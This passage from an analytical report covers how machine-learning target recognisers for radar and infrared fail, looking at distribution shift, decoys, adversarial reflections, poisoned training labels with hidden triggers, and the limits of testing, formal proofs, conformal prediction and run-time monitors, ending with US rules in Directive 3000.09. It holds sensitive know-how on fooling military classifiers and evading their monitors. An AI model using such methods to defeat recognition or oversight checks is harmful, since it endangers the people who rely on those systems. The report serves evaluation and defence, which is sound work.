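The table gives the accuracy of four of the ten classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested. Chance is 2.5%.

| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | HDANet | LDSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 79.5% | 60.9% |
| Polarisation | 83.1% | 84.6% | 63.1% | 55.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30–60° | 43.1% | 39.9% | 32.9% | 28.3% |
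| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 21.1% | 26.4% | 16.4% | 22.5% |
| Scene, from simple to cluttered | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% | 29.7% |

ConvNeXt's score fell by 8 to 13 points when the radar's settings changed, and by 53 to 80 points when the ground or the viewing direction changed. Accuracy in the top row is probably inflated too, because Liu and colleagues split the images at random between the training and test sets. Shaya notes that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, so many test images must have had a close match in the training set.

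Shaya repeated the scene change with parts of the image erased. With the full image, ConvNeXt scored 96.8% on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8% on new scenes. With the background alone, accuracy fell from 75.6% on the training scenes to 6.9% on new ones, so nearly everything the network had learned about the ground was useless elsewhere. Simply blacking out the background in both training and testing raised accuracy on new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, because the old background had been misleading the network.

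Even then, about 69% of the answers were wrong. One reason is that buildings and trees change the image of the vehicle itself. Another is that the erased images still included some ground. Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide, but the typical box drawn around a vehicle was 45 pixels wide and filled only about a third of the square.

HDANet did best on new scenes, with 33.6%. During training, it also learns to mark out the vehicle's area in the image. This separates the vehicle from the ground, with a result similar to what Shaya got by erasing the background.

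LDSF uses features from physics. It describes a vehicle as a set of scattering centres, the few places that return most of the energy. The strength of each echo varies with radar frequency f as

A · (f / f₀)^α

where f₀ is the radar's centre frequency, A is the size of the echo and α depends on the shape that produced it. In the standard model α is 1 for a corner made of flat plates, ½ for a cylinder and 0 for a sphere. These numbers describe the metal and not the grass, so in principle they should hold up better on new ground. They did, by 13 points over ConvNeXt. But LDSF was 15 points worse than ConvNeXt when the depression angle changed, and 28 points worse when the frequency band or the polarisation did. Liu and colleagues explain that it uses the phase of the radar wave as well as its strength, and phase is more sensitive to angle and sensor settings. Its clear advantage was therefore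 limited to new ground. It was about level with ConvNeXt when a different side of the vehicle faced the radar, and worse under the other changes.

Wider training data is the most obvious remedy, but its benefit depends on what the extra images show. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on 230 images per type, varied the depression angles of those images, and tested it at angles not used in training. Accuracy depended mostly on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

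Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, training at 30° and 60° gave 71.3%, and training at 15° and 30° gave only 63.9%. The last result was lower because the 15° images replaced more useful ones taken at 30°. The result might be different with far more images at every angle. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore collect images close to the conditions expected in use, though this may be impossible for an adversary's vehicles.

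Adding altered copies of existing images to the training set takes little effort and can raise accuracy. Belloni and colleagues also trained networks on radar images of three model vehicles in a laboratory, with turret positions and backgrounds that differed between training and testing. Adding shifted and artificially noisy copies raised accuracy from 78.5% to 92.5%. On MSTAR, where conditions hardly change, shifted copies raised it from 95.5% to 98.2%. The laboratory gain was large, but the figures are not comparable with those for ATRNet-STAR because the test had only three vehicle types.

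Simulation could supply images of vehicles and angles that nobody has recorded. But Liu and colleagues note that simulated images differ from real ones in the clutter, the vehicle's echoes and speckle, the grainy noise of radar images. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these differences often limit the direct use of simulated images. Shaya suggests using simulation to fill gaps between angles but did not try it.

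In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone and satellite images, identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, while soldiers did so 84% of the time. Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow, a distribution shift that armies meet every winter. These figures come from press reporting, not a published test, and describe the software as it was then. They are useful mainly as a sign that the problem also occurred outside laboratories.

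### Vehicles that are missing from the list

An ordinary classifier has to choose one of its training classes, so it will always misidentify a vehicle type outside them. When a library of reference images lacks some types, researchers can measure which classes the classifier assigns them to.

Shaya trained ConvNeXt on images of 30 vehicle types at two depression angles and 10 other types at only one, then tested it at the angle missing for those 10. In the comparison case, the training data had no images of any of the 40 types at the test angle.

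| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the 10 missing types when the other 30 had them | Missing types labelled as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Filling most of the library made recognition of the missing types worse. At a gap of 45°, the network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 better-documented types and only 1.5% as another missing type. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to associate the general look of the test angle with those 30 types, because only they had appeared at that angle during training.

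The vehicle types that an army has documented best at a given angle might be its own or an enemy's. If it has photographed a civilian truck only from the side, the network could then label the truck as a military vehicle in a radar image taken from steeply above. Users would have little warning, because the network still recognised the 30 complete types 69% of the time at that angle.

The usual remedy is to let the software answer "unknown" when no score is high enough. With ordinary classification scores this works less well than it seems, because the formula that turns the network's totals into scores uses only the differences between them. Take a network with three types and invented totals of 6, 2 and 1. The top score is

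e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) = 97.6%.

An unfamiliar object that matches nothing well might produce totals of 1, −3 and −4. All three are five lower than before, but the differences between them are the same, so the top score is again 97.6%. A threshold of 95% would accept both objects.

Designers can apply the threshold to another measure, such as the absolute quality of the match. The Lincoln Laboratory system of 1993 did this by requiring a minimum correlation, but it still labelled some clutter as armoured personnel carriers. A stricter threshold would reject more unfamiliar objects, but also more real targets seen in unusual conditions.

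Shaya proposes a rule that doesn't require a better network. The operator normally knows the radar's angle, so software can compare it with the angle of the nearest reference image for each vehicle type and pass the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This should catch gaps like those in the experiment, though Shaya has not measured how many errors it would prevent or how many cases analysts would receive. The rule would not help with a vehicle that is missing from the library, or with a known vehicle on unfamiliar ground.

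### High scores for wrong answers

A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with a low score, since an analyst can then set it aside. Shaya describes the errors on missing types as "confident" identifications, but the experiment recorded only which type ranked first, not its score, so it does not show that the errors were confident. The clearest measurement of confident error so far is still from Chan's missile detector, which in one test frame was wrong about nearly every pixel it scored at 95% or more.

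A change of scene could create a large gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose ConvNeXt's average confidence on familiar scenes matched its accuracy there, 96.8%. If its confidence stayed the same on new scenes, where it was right 22.8% of the time, it would be overconfident by 74 percentage points. Ideally, a network's confidence would fall on unfamiliar images, but it is not directly trained to do this because every training image comes from a familiar scene.

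With labelled images from the new conditions, engineers could correct the scores and retrain the network, and retraining should improve the answers too. Both would matter most, but are also hardest, in a place or season from which nobody has labelled images yet.

In the best-known military example, reported by Defense One in 2021, a US Air Force general said that an experimental targeting program that had seemed about 90% accurate was right perhaps 25% of the time on new data. Its training images showed missiles at a slant, and the new ones showed them from almost directly above. The general called the program confidently wrong and blamed the training data. The Air Force published no test with his remark, and the program is now at least five years old. His explanation is credible, because a large change of angle also greatly lowered scores in Shaya's experiments.

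## Decoys, camouflage and adversarial inputs

The change of angle that misled the Air Force program was accidental, but an opponent can look for such changes and cause them deliberately. A test score then no longer predicts how often the software will fail. Suppose a network misses 2% of launchers in a test. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses every launcher in a column of 20 is 0.02²⁰, effectively zero. But if the misses share a cause, such as a certain net over the cab, an opponent who discovers this can put one on all 20 vehicles, and the network may miss every one. More images would not help much, because each would show the same kind of net.

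The average result therefore matters less than the worst result an opponent has the means to cause. A weakness may be hard to find without access to the software, but an opponent who finds one can reuse it until the defenders notice.

### Warheads and decoys

Physical deception is much older than neural networks. Armies used inflatable tanks in the Second World War, and camouflage reduced detections by Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 radar system. Deception is particularly hard to counter in missile defence. Above the atmosphere, there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, so both can follow the same path. The interceptor has to tell them apart by how they appear to its sensors.

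In *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, Silberman (1998) simulated five seconds of infrared signal from a warhead and from the unit that spins and releases it. The warhead spins steadily, while the unit is larger and tumbles, so it looks brighter and flickers more. Average brightness alone separated all five simulated warheads from all five units. But nobody had designed the unit to look like a warhead, and a decoy's designer would try to remove these differences.

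The effect of a better decoy is easiest to calculate with a single measurement x, such as brightness. Assume that warheads and decoys are equally common and that x follows a bell curve for each, with means μ_w and μ_d and the same standard deviation σ. The separation between them is

K = |μ_w − μ_d| / σ.

At any value of x, the best guess is the class whose curve is higher there. The two curves cross halfway between the means, which is K/2 standard deviations from each. A warhead falls on the wrong side of that point with probability Φ(−K/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The same is true of a decoy, so the error rate is

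½Φ(−K/2) + ½Φ(−K/2) = Φ(−K/2).

No classifier that receives only x can do better, because any other rule would choose the less likely class for some values of x. Silberman noted that neural networks can draw almost any boundary between classes. That helps when the real curves have awkward shapes, but it cannot separate objects whose measurements overlap.

An interceptor can hit only one object, so Silberman's method picks the object that looks most like a warhead. With one warhead and one decoy, the error rate is Φ(−K/√2). The table also gives the error rate with ten decoys, assuming their measurements vary independently.

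| Separation K | Error when judging one object | Error when choosing between a warhead and one decoy | Error when choosing among a warhead and ten decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 16% | 8% | 34% |
| 1 | 31% | 24% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 91% |

Silberman acknowledged that real measurements seldom follow bell curves of equal width, so the exact figures are only illustrative. They still show that poor decoys add little difficulty even in large numbers, while ten good ones can make the defence pick the wrong object most of the time. An opponent can also reduce K by making the warhead look like a decoy.

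This problem appeared in early American flight tests. In 1997 and 1998 a kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that collides with the target, flew past a mock warhead and other objects to observe them. According to the *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys white paper* (2019) from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the programme, it could not distinguish some of the objects from the warhead, and later intercept tests used decoys that were easy to tell apart. The organisation's *Decoys and Discrimination In Test IFT-8* (2002) argued that extra balloons in one later test had not made the task harder, as the table's first row would suggest. The defenders also knew in advance how every object would look. The software compared its measurements with stored descriptions of the warhead and decoys, and a real attacker would not supply those descriptions.

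The 1997 test had other problems. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a review by Congress's auditors, records that the contractors, Boeing and TRW, reported meeting their main objectives despite some sensor abnormalities. The auditors found that the sensor often detected targets where there were none and that the contractors had analysed only about 12 of more than 60 seconds of data, according to Fox News' *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed*. A Pentagon spokesman replied, as HeraldNet reported, that this hardware had left the programme more than four years earlier and that its replacement used a different sensor. His reply is a fair answer to the criticism of the sensor but does not address the criticism of the decoys, since a new sensor also needs a test against decoys that resemble the warhead.

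### Adversarial inputs

A decoy can exploit a real overlap between two kinds of object. An adversarial input exploits the network itself: someone alters an input deliberately so that the network misclassifies it, often in a way that would not mislead a person. In the usual definition, an image x has the correct label y, and a change δ, no larger than a set limit ε, is adversarial if

f(x + δ) ≠ y,

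where f is the network's answer.

Small changes can have large effects because a network adds up contributions from thousands of pixels. Suppose each pixel in an 88 by 88 image (7,744 pixels) has equal influence on a score. If every pixel changes by the same small amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about √7,744 = 88 times that amount. If all the changes push the score the same way, it moves by 7,744 times that amount. A network can therefore tolerate random noise well and still fail under a much weaker disturbance chosen deliberately.

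In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), Peng, Peng and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology tested how reflections from small extra objects affect target recognition in radar images. They added simulated reflections to 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight of their networks had classified correctly. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 46% with one added reflection, 23% with two and 13% with three.

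The wrong answers also had high scores. For AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, the wrong vehicle type's score averaged between 86% and 91%. An analyst who set aside low-scoring identifications would have kept many of these errors. The scores were high partly because of the test's design, though, since the team's search tried to push the correct type's score below 10%.

Newer networks still have this weakness. In *SRAW-Attack* (2026), standard attacks that alter pixels directly succeeded about 70 to 73% of the time on average across eight networks. Against ConvNeXt, the network in many of Shaya's experiments, they succeeded 60 to 65% of the time.

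### From altered pixels to real objects

These results assume an opponent who can alter the pixels of an image after the radar has produced it. Someone with that access to a military computer could often do simpler damage, such as deleting the images.

Some pixel attacks are also fragile. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, one fooled the networks 99.8% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time after the team slightly blurred the images. Blurring is not a general defence, since it reduced another pixel attack's success rate only from 86% to 83%. It reduced the success rate of the attack with three added reflections from 87% to 70%.

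Added reflections are more realistic because an opponent could in principle produce them with metal objects near a vehicle, but Peng and colleagues added them by computer and left real-world trials to future work. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on radar recognition, only simulated it. A Chinese survey of the field, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, calls even the attacks that model radar reflections "pseudo-physical". *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) claims only "strong potential" for physical use. In visible light, researchers have fooled networks with real objects, such as stickers on road signs, but mostly at short range.

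A physical attack on radar also has to work when the attacker is unsure of the radar's viewing angle. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew this angle, which affects how strongly a metal object reflects. Without that assumption, Lemeire and colleagues fooled AConvNet 69% of the time with four simulated reflectors, while Peng and colleagues had fooled the same kind of network 92% of the time with three. The simulations differ too much for an exact comparison, but an unknown angle probably makes deception harder without preventing it.

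Both figures also come from attacks with full access to the network. When Peng and colleagues tried their altered images on networks other than the one used to make them, the success rate averaged 26%. All eight networks had learned from the same MSTAR images, so a military network trained on secret data might be harder still to fool. Secrecy therefore helps, but an error rate of one in four would still be serious if an opponent could cause it at will.

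### What adversarial training recovers and costs

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter images during training and teach the network to give the correct answer for them. Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet in three ways and compared the resulting networks' accuracy.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on added reflections | Trained on pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
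| Unaltered | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One added reflection | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two added reflections | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three added reflections | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| Pixel changes | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on added reflections roughly doubled accuracy against one reflection and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than a point. But it made the network much less accurate against pixel changes, and training on pixel changes gave almost no protection against reflections. A defender therefore has to guess what kind of attack to expect, and an opponent who learns of the choice can use another kind. Even the network trained on reflections misclassified more than half of the images with three added reflections.

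An earlier MIT Lincoln Laboratory study, *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (Goodwin, Brown and colleagues, 2018), found less benefit from adversarial training. It used simulated radar images of simple shapes, such as cones and cylinders, and measured the smallest change that would alter the network's answer, as a fraction of the image's overall strength. Adversarial training raised that fraction from 2.01% to 2.13%, a gain about as large as the variation in the results, and lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.1%.

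*ARMOR* (2026) describes adversarial training as particularly effective for radar recognition but notes that it often needs larger networks, which take longer to run. The extra computation matters on a drone or satellite with limited power. Adversarial training also does not guarantee the right answer, which would require a formal proof of robustness.

### Corrupted training data

An opponent can also tamper with the data before training. If someone changes the labels on some images, the network may learn to classify a launcher as a truck. A subtler method trains the network to make an error only when a particular mark appears. Tests on ordinary images would still give good results, because none of them contains the mark. Adversarial training would not correct false labels, because it uses those labels as the correct answers.

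Engineers often use public images or begin with weights that someone else has trained, as the Missouri team did in its search for Chinese missile sites. An opponent could tamper with either. It may not even need access to a computer. If it parks convincing dummies at a base for years, analysts may label images of them as launchers, and a network trained on those images will learn to recognise the dummies.

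Engineers can reduce the risk by recording where each image came from and keeping a test set whose labels they have confirmed by other means. Confirming those labels may be the hardest part when the images show an enemy's vehicles.

### Several sensors and human reviewers

Defenders can reply that an opponent has to fool more than one network. A decoy that matches a warhead in infrared may still look different to a radar. If two measurements vary independently and have separations K₁ and K₂, their combined separation is

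K = √(K₁² + K₂²).

When software judges objects one at a time, a decoy with an infrared separation of 1 gives an error rate of 31%. Adding a radar measurement with a separation of 3 raises the combined separation, K, to 3.2 and cuts the error rate to 6%. But if the decoy's designer also reduces the radar separation to 1, the error rate is 24%. The second sensor makes deception harder because the decoy must copy two properties at once, but it protects much less against an opponent willing to build such a decoy.

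Kitzman (2001), in *Parametric Multispectral Infrared Bulk Filtering for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, applied a similar idea within a single sensor. A large, cool warhead and a small, hot fragment of burning rocket fuel can appear equally bright in one infrared band, but measuring a second band separates them. The evidence comes from a simulation in which the fragments were not designed to resemble a warhead. Kitzman mentioned countermeasures only as a class that engineers could add later.

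Human review has not been tested any better against deception. Peng and colleagues and Lemeire and colleagues attacked neural networks that process radar images, without an analyst or a second sensor. Marcum and colleagues had people check the software's candidates, but nobody was trying to fool them. Human review may also protect less against altered radar images than against altered photographs. Lemeire and colleagues point out that radar images are hard for people to interpret, so an attacker has less need to make the changes subtle.

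Reviewers are more useful against decoys than against concealment. They can reject a false launcher that the software reports, but they may never see a real one if an opponent causes the software to miss it. This happened by accident with one missile site in the Missouri search.

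## Testing and verification

Before a government relies on a learned detector for a decision about weapons, testers would have to show that it misses few enough real targets and raises few enough false alarms at the threshold operators will use. Those rates must hold in the places, seasons and viewing angles of actual use, and against an opponent trying to cause errors. Confidence scores must match how often the detector is right, and operators need some warning when an image is unlike those the detector was trained on. The detector must still meet all these requirements after every update.

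The amount of evidence needed depends on what the software is used for. Software that marks photographs for an analyst can be useful with a modest record, but software that helps confirm a nuclear attack needs error rates so low that testers may have no practical way to measure them.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a detector misses a share p of launches, and that the trials are independent, so a miss in one makes a miss in another no more likely. The probability of getting through n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

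(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. The result is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A detector with a higher miss rate would miss at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes 299 launches without a miss, and showing a false alarm rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a false alarm. Any miss or false alarm increases the number needed. The table uses the estimate of about 65 real launches a year, derived from the Space Force's figures.

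| Errors seen | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Years to record that many launches | Trials to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 4.6 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 473 | 7.3 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 628 | 9.7 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 773 | 11.9 | 7.8 million |

A detector that meets the requirement can easily fail the 299-launch test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, its chance of detecting all 299 launches is 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%. Testers need either a detector much better than the requirement or many more launches.

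The same calculation limits what earlier results can prove. Northrop Grumman's false-track software discarded no real event in its trial, but if the sample contained about 83 real events, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.5%. The newer University of Missouri network found all 16 missile sites in its search area, which is compatible with missing 17% of such sites. (For so few trials the 3/n shortcut is slightly too pessimistic and gives 19%.)

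The result of a false-alarm test depends on what testers count as a trial. A sensor that records a million pixels every second supplies three million pixel tests in three seconds, but three seconds without a false alarm is almost no evidence about how often the system would give a false warning of an attack. Time is a better unit for measuring false attack warnings. To show with 95% confidence that a system gives one less than once in ten years, testers would need 30 years without one, using the same software throughout. They could test two sensors separately and multiply the error rates, but the product would be too low if the sensors' errors shared a cause.

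### Why more images are not always more trials

Even the 4.6 years in the table is optimistic, because it counts all types of missile together. If the 65 launches a year were spread evenly over ten types, collecting 299 of each would take 46 years, and none of those launches would be part of a large attack.

Simulation can produce thousands of launches in a day, but they are not independent trials. Suppose engineers paste simulated missiles onto 10 recorded backgrounds, 30 missiles to each. If one background contains thin cloud that hides a dim exhaust, the detector may miss all 30. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that such a test is worth with

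n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 300/15.5, or 19. A clean record would then give an upper bound of about 15%, not 1%. Repeated photographs of one vehicle cause the same problem.

A simulator also leaves things out. If a share q of real launches happens in conditions that it omits, then

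real miss rate = (1 − q) × (miss rate in simulated conditions) + q × (miss rate in omitted conditions).

Simulation is much better for finding faults than for proving that few remain. If q = 2% and a detector never fails in the simulator, its real miss rate could still be anything from 0 to 2%, and a billion more simulated launches would not narrow that range.

Engineers were concerned about the quality of test data long before modern networks. In *Automatic Target Recognition: State of the Art Survey*, Bir Bhanu (1986) asked whether a test database was "representative, independent, and large enough". Systems had scored well on very limited data and then produced many false alarms in practice. Bhanu considered synthetic images useful for early design but wanted the final evaluation to use real ones. He advised training with 10 to 200 images for each combination of target type, viewing direction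 and scenario. With ten types, 12 directions and 20 scenarios, that means 24,000 to 480,000 images.

The variety of examples matters as much as their number. Majumder (2024), in *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, argues that users should not trust a radar classifier unless its labelled examples cover the target's important features from different angles and in different noise and clutter. Testers can apply the same idea by deliberately sampling hard conditions and reporting an error rate for each, because a single average could hide poor performance in one condition, such as snow.

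### What a proof can guarantee

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves as required for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. For image classifiers the usual requirement is local robustness. Starting from one image x, a proof shows that the network f gives the same answer for every image x′ whose pixels are all within ε of the originals:

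f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

A network with two pixels is enough to show how this works. Suppose their brightness is x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, and that the network calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and m = 2h₁ − h₂.

The network outputs "launcher" if m is positive. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ at most 0.7, so m is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1. This short calculation shows that the output stays the same for all of the infinitely many images within these limits.

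With changes of up to 0.15, the same method gives m ≥ −0.2, which doesn't prove that the answer is safe. It is still safe, because the true minimum of m is 0.1. The method's bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs only when the first pixel is dark, with the largest h₂, which occurs only when that pixel is bright. More exact methods avoid such mistakes by tracking which hidden units are switched on, but a network with 300 hidden units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

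In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified prototype networks for preventing collisions between aircraft without checking every combination of active and inactive neurons. Each network had about 13,000 weights, compared with 48 million in the Missouri team's first missile-site network.

Researchers have since obtained guarantees for much larger networks, but usually only against small changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, describes a statistical method that adds random noise to many copies of a photograph and takes the network's most common answer. For 49% of the test photographs, this answer was correct and was guaranteed, with high confidence, to stay the same under any change of total size below 0.5. Total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running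 from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a photograph with about 150,000 values, a change of 0.5 alters each value by 0.0013, about a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Turning one pixel of a radar image from black to white is a change of 1, so adding a few bright reflections would fall outside the guarantee.

None of these proofs can establish that an object is a missile. The collision networks had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could write down what the network should do when another aircraft was far away and slow. Nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels show a missile. A local robustness proof only checks whether the network's answer stays the same when an image's pixels change within a set limit. If the network misclassifies a crane as a launcher, the proof may guarantee the same error for every altered image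 within that limit. The proof does not cover images of other cranes, or of the same crane from another side.

Proofs are more useful when engineers can state exactly what the software must do. They could try to prove, for instance, that a weapon's control program never permits an attack outside a set area or after a set time. Such a guarantee would limit the damage from a recognition error, but it would not make recognition more accurate.

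### Checks on each answer

Some methods are meant to show how far a user can trust a particular answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers that should include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

Suppose engineers set aside 99 labelled images. For each image they calculate 1 minus the network's score for the correct type, so a larger value means a worse prediction. They sort the values and take the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For a new image, the software lists every type with a score of at least 0.3. Scores of 0.55 for a launcher, 0.35 for a crane and 0.10 for a truck would produce the list "launcher or crane". If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values. It therefore has a 90% chance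 of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the list contains the correct type.

The method works with any network, even a badly calibrated one, but only if the new image comes from the same source as the 99 images. Snow or an opponent's camouflage violates that condition, and the software would still label its lists 90% reliable. The lists also cannot include a vehicle type that the network never learned.

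The 90% figure is an average over all objects. If one image in a thousand shows a launcher, the software could leave "launcher" off the list every time and still meet its target. Engineers can calculate a separate limit for launchers, but a useful 99% guarantee needs at least 99 labelled launcher images that represent the conditions of use. For missile launches, that again requires years of data.

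A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks whether a new input resembles the training data. One common design uses the numbers that a late layer of the network produces for each image. Engineers record the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of each number over the training images. For a new image with values xⱼ, the monitor calculates

d² = Σⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

and raises a flag if d² is too large. Shaya's proposed check on the radar's viewing angle is a simpler monitor.

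These monitors rely on error-prone images looking unusual in the features they measure. A good decoy is designed to look ordinary, so a monitor may miss the decoys that fool the network. Monitors can also flag too many familiar images. If only one image in a thousand is unfamiliar and a monitor flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, about 98% of its flags will be false.

Someone also has to decide in advance what happens after a flag. An analyst looking for a permanent missile site can order another photograph, but an interceptor closing on a warhead doesn't have time for that. If the only alternative to using the network's output is to do nothing, the interceptor may miss even when the flag is correct.

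Explanation maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. Some methods calculate how much the score for that answer would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Others cover one region at a time and measure the drop in score. A map could reveal that a network relied on grass instead of a tank, if the map correctly shows what the network used.

Some saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that influenced a network's output, do not reflect what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones, which erased everything the networks had learned. The maps from some popular methods barely changed.

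A method can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two bright points is enough for a full score, covering one leaves the score unchanged, so the map marks neither, although covering both would reduce the score to zero. Even an accurate map shows only where the evidence lay. If the map colours a launcher, the network may have learned the shape of the vehicle, or it may be responding to the type of net over its cab. Blacking out the vehicle across a whole test set, as Belloni and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence than looking at a few persuasive maps.

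### Retesting after retraining

Engineers must retrain a network when an enemy introduces a new missile, but retraining can change every weight, including those that help to recognise older missiles. Strictly speaking, the earlier tests measured a different program, so the count of clean trials returns to zero. With about 65 launches a year, a network retrained annually could never reach 299 clean trials before its replacement. Even if it never failed in those launches, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 4.5%.

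An update can improve average performance and still be unsafe. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 1,000 test targets and the new one misses 15. The update may have corrected 15 old misses and added 10 new ones. If all 10 new misses are the same type of launcher, the update has created a serious weakness that is not visible in the total. Losses like this do happen. When Cannaday and colleagues added empty pads to their training data, the detection rate for launchers fell, and Shaya found that filling most of a reference library made the remaining vehicles harder to recognise.

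Engineers can manage the risk by freezing each version and recording its weights, training images and threshold. They then run the old and new versions on the same test set and compare the results for each target type and condition, which is called regression testing. They can also run the new version on live data for a while without anyone acting on its output, and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

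A test set becomes less reliable with reuse, because each time developers adjust the network in response to the results, they fit it a little more closely to those images. An independent team therefore needs to keep some images secret and replace them regularly, which is expensive when real examples are scarce.

### What US rules require

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, contains the main US rules on testing autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

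Both kinds must go through rigorous verification and realistic testing. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. The weapon must also keep to the intended time and area, or else stop the attack or ask an operator. This standard is demanding, since most published tests of learned detectors include no adversary. The directive leaves it to the Pentagon's research chief to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and to the Pentagon's chief AI office to issue guidance on how to test AI.

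Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The officials have to judge what "substantially" means, so retraining on one new missile may or may not require new approval. The directive requires testing after any change to the system, even one that doesn't need a new senior review.

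Many detectors in this field are exempt from some or all of these rules. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, nor do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast attacks. The directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system, which seems to exclude most early warning and satellite image analysis. A network could therefore find a launcher, and a person could approve an attack on it, without anyone testing the network under Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

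The same weapon can also fall under different rules depending on how an armed force uses it, even though its target-recognition software is just as likely to be wrong either way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though operators have used it only with a person approving each attack.

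Outsiders can't check how strict the Pentagon's reviews of lethal autonomous weapons are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers.

The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December. The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and called for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It distinguishes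 reliability, which means working without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which includes conditions outside those intended. The testing methods may not become public, since the memorandum allows classified versions.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Directive 3000.09 does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. This is a fair description of the directive, but Pentagon policy also includes the detailed guidance that other offices write.

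### Who does the testing

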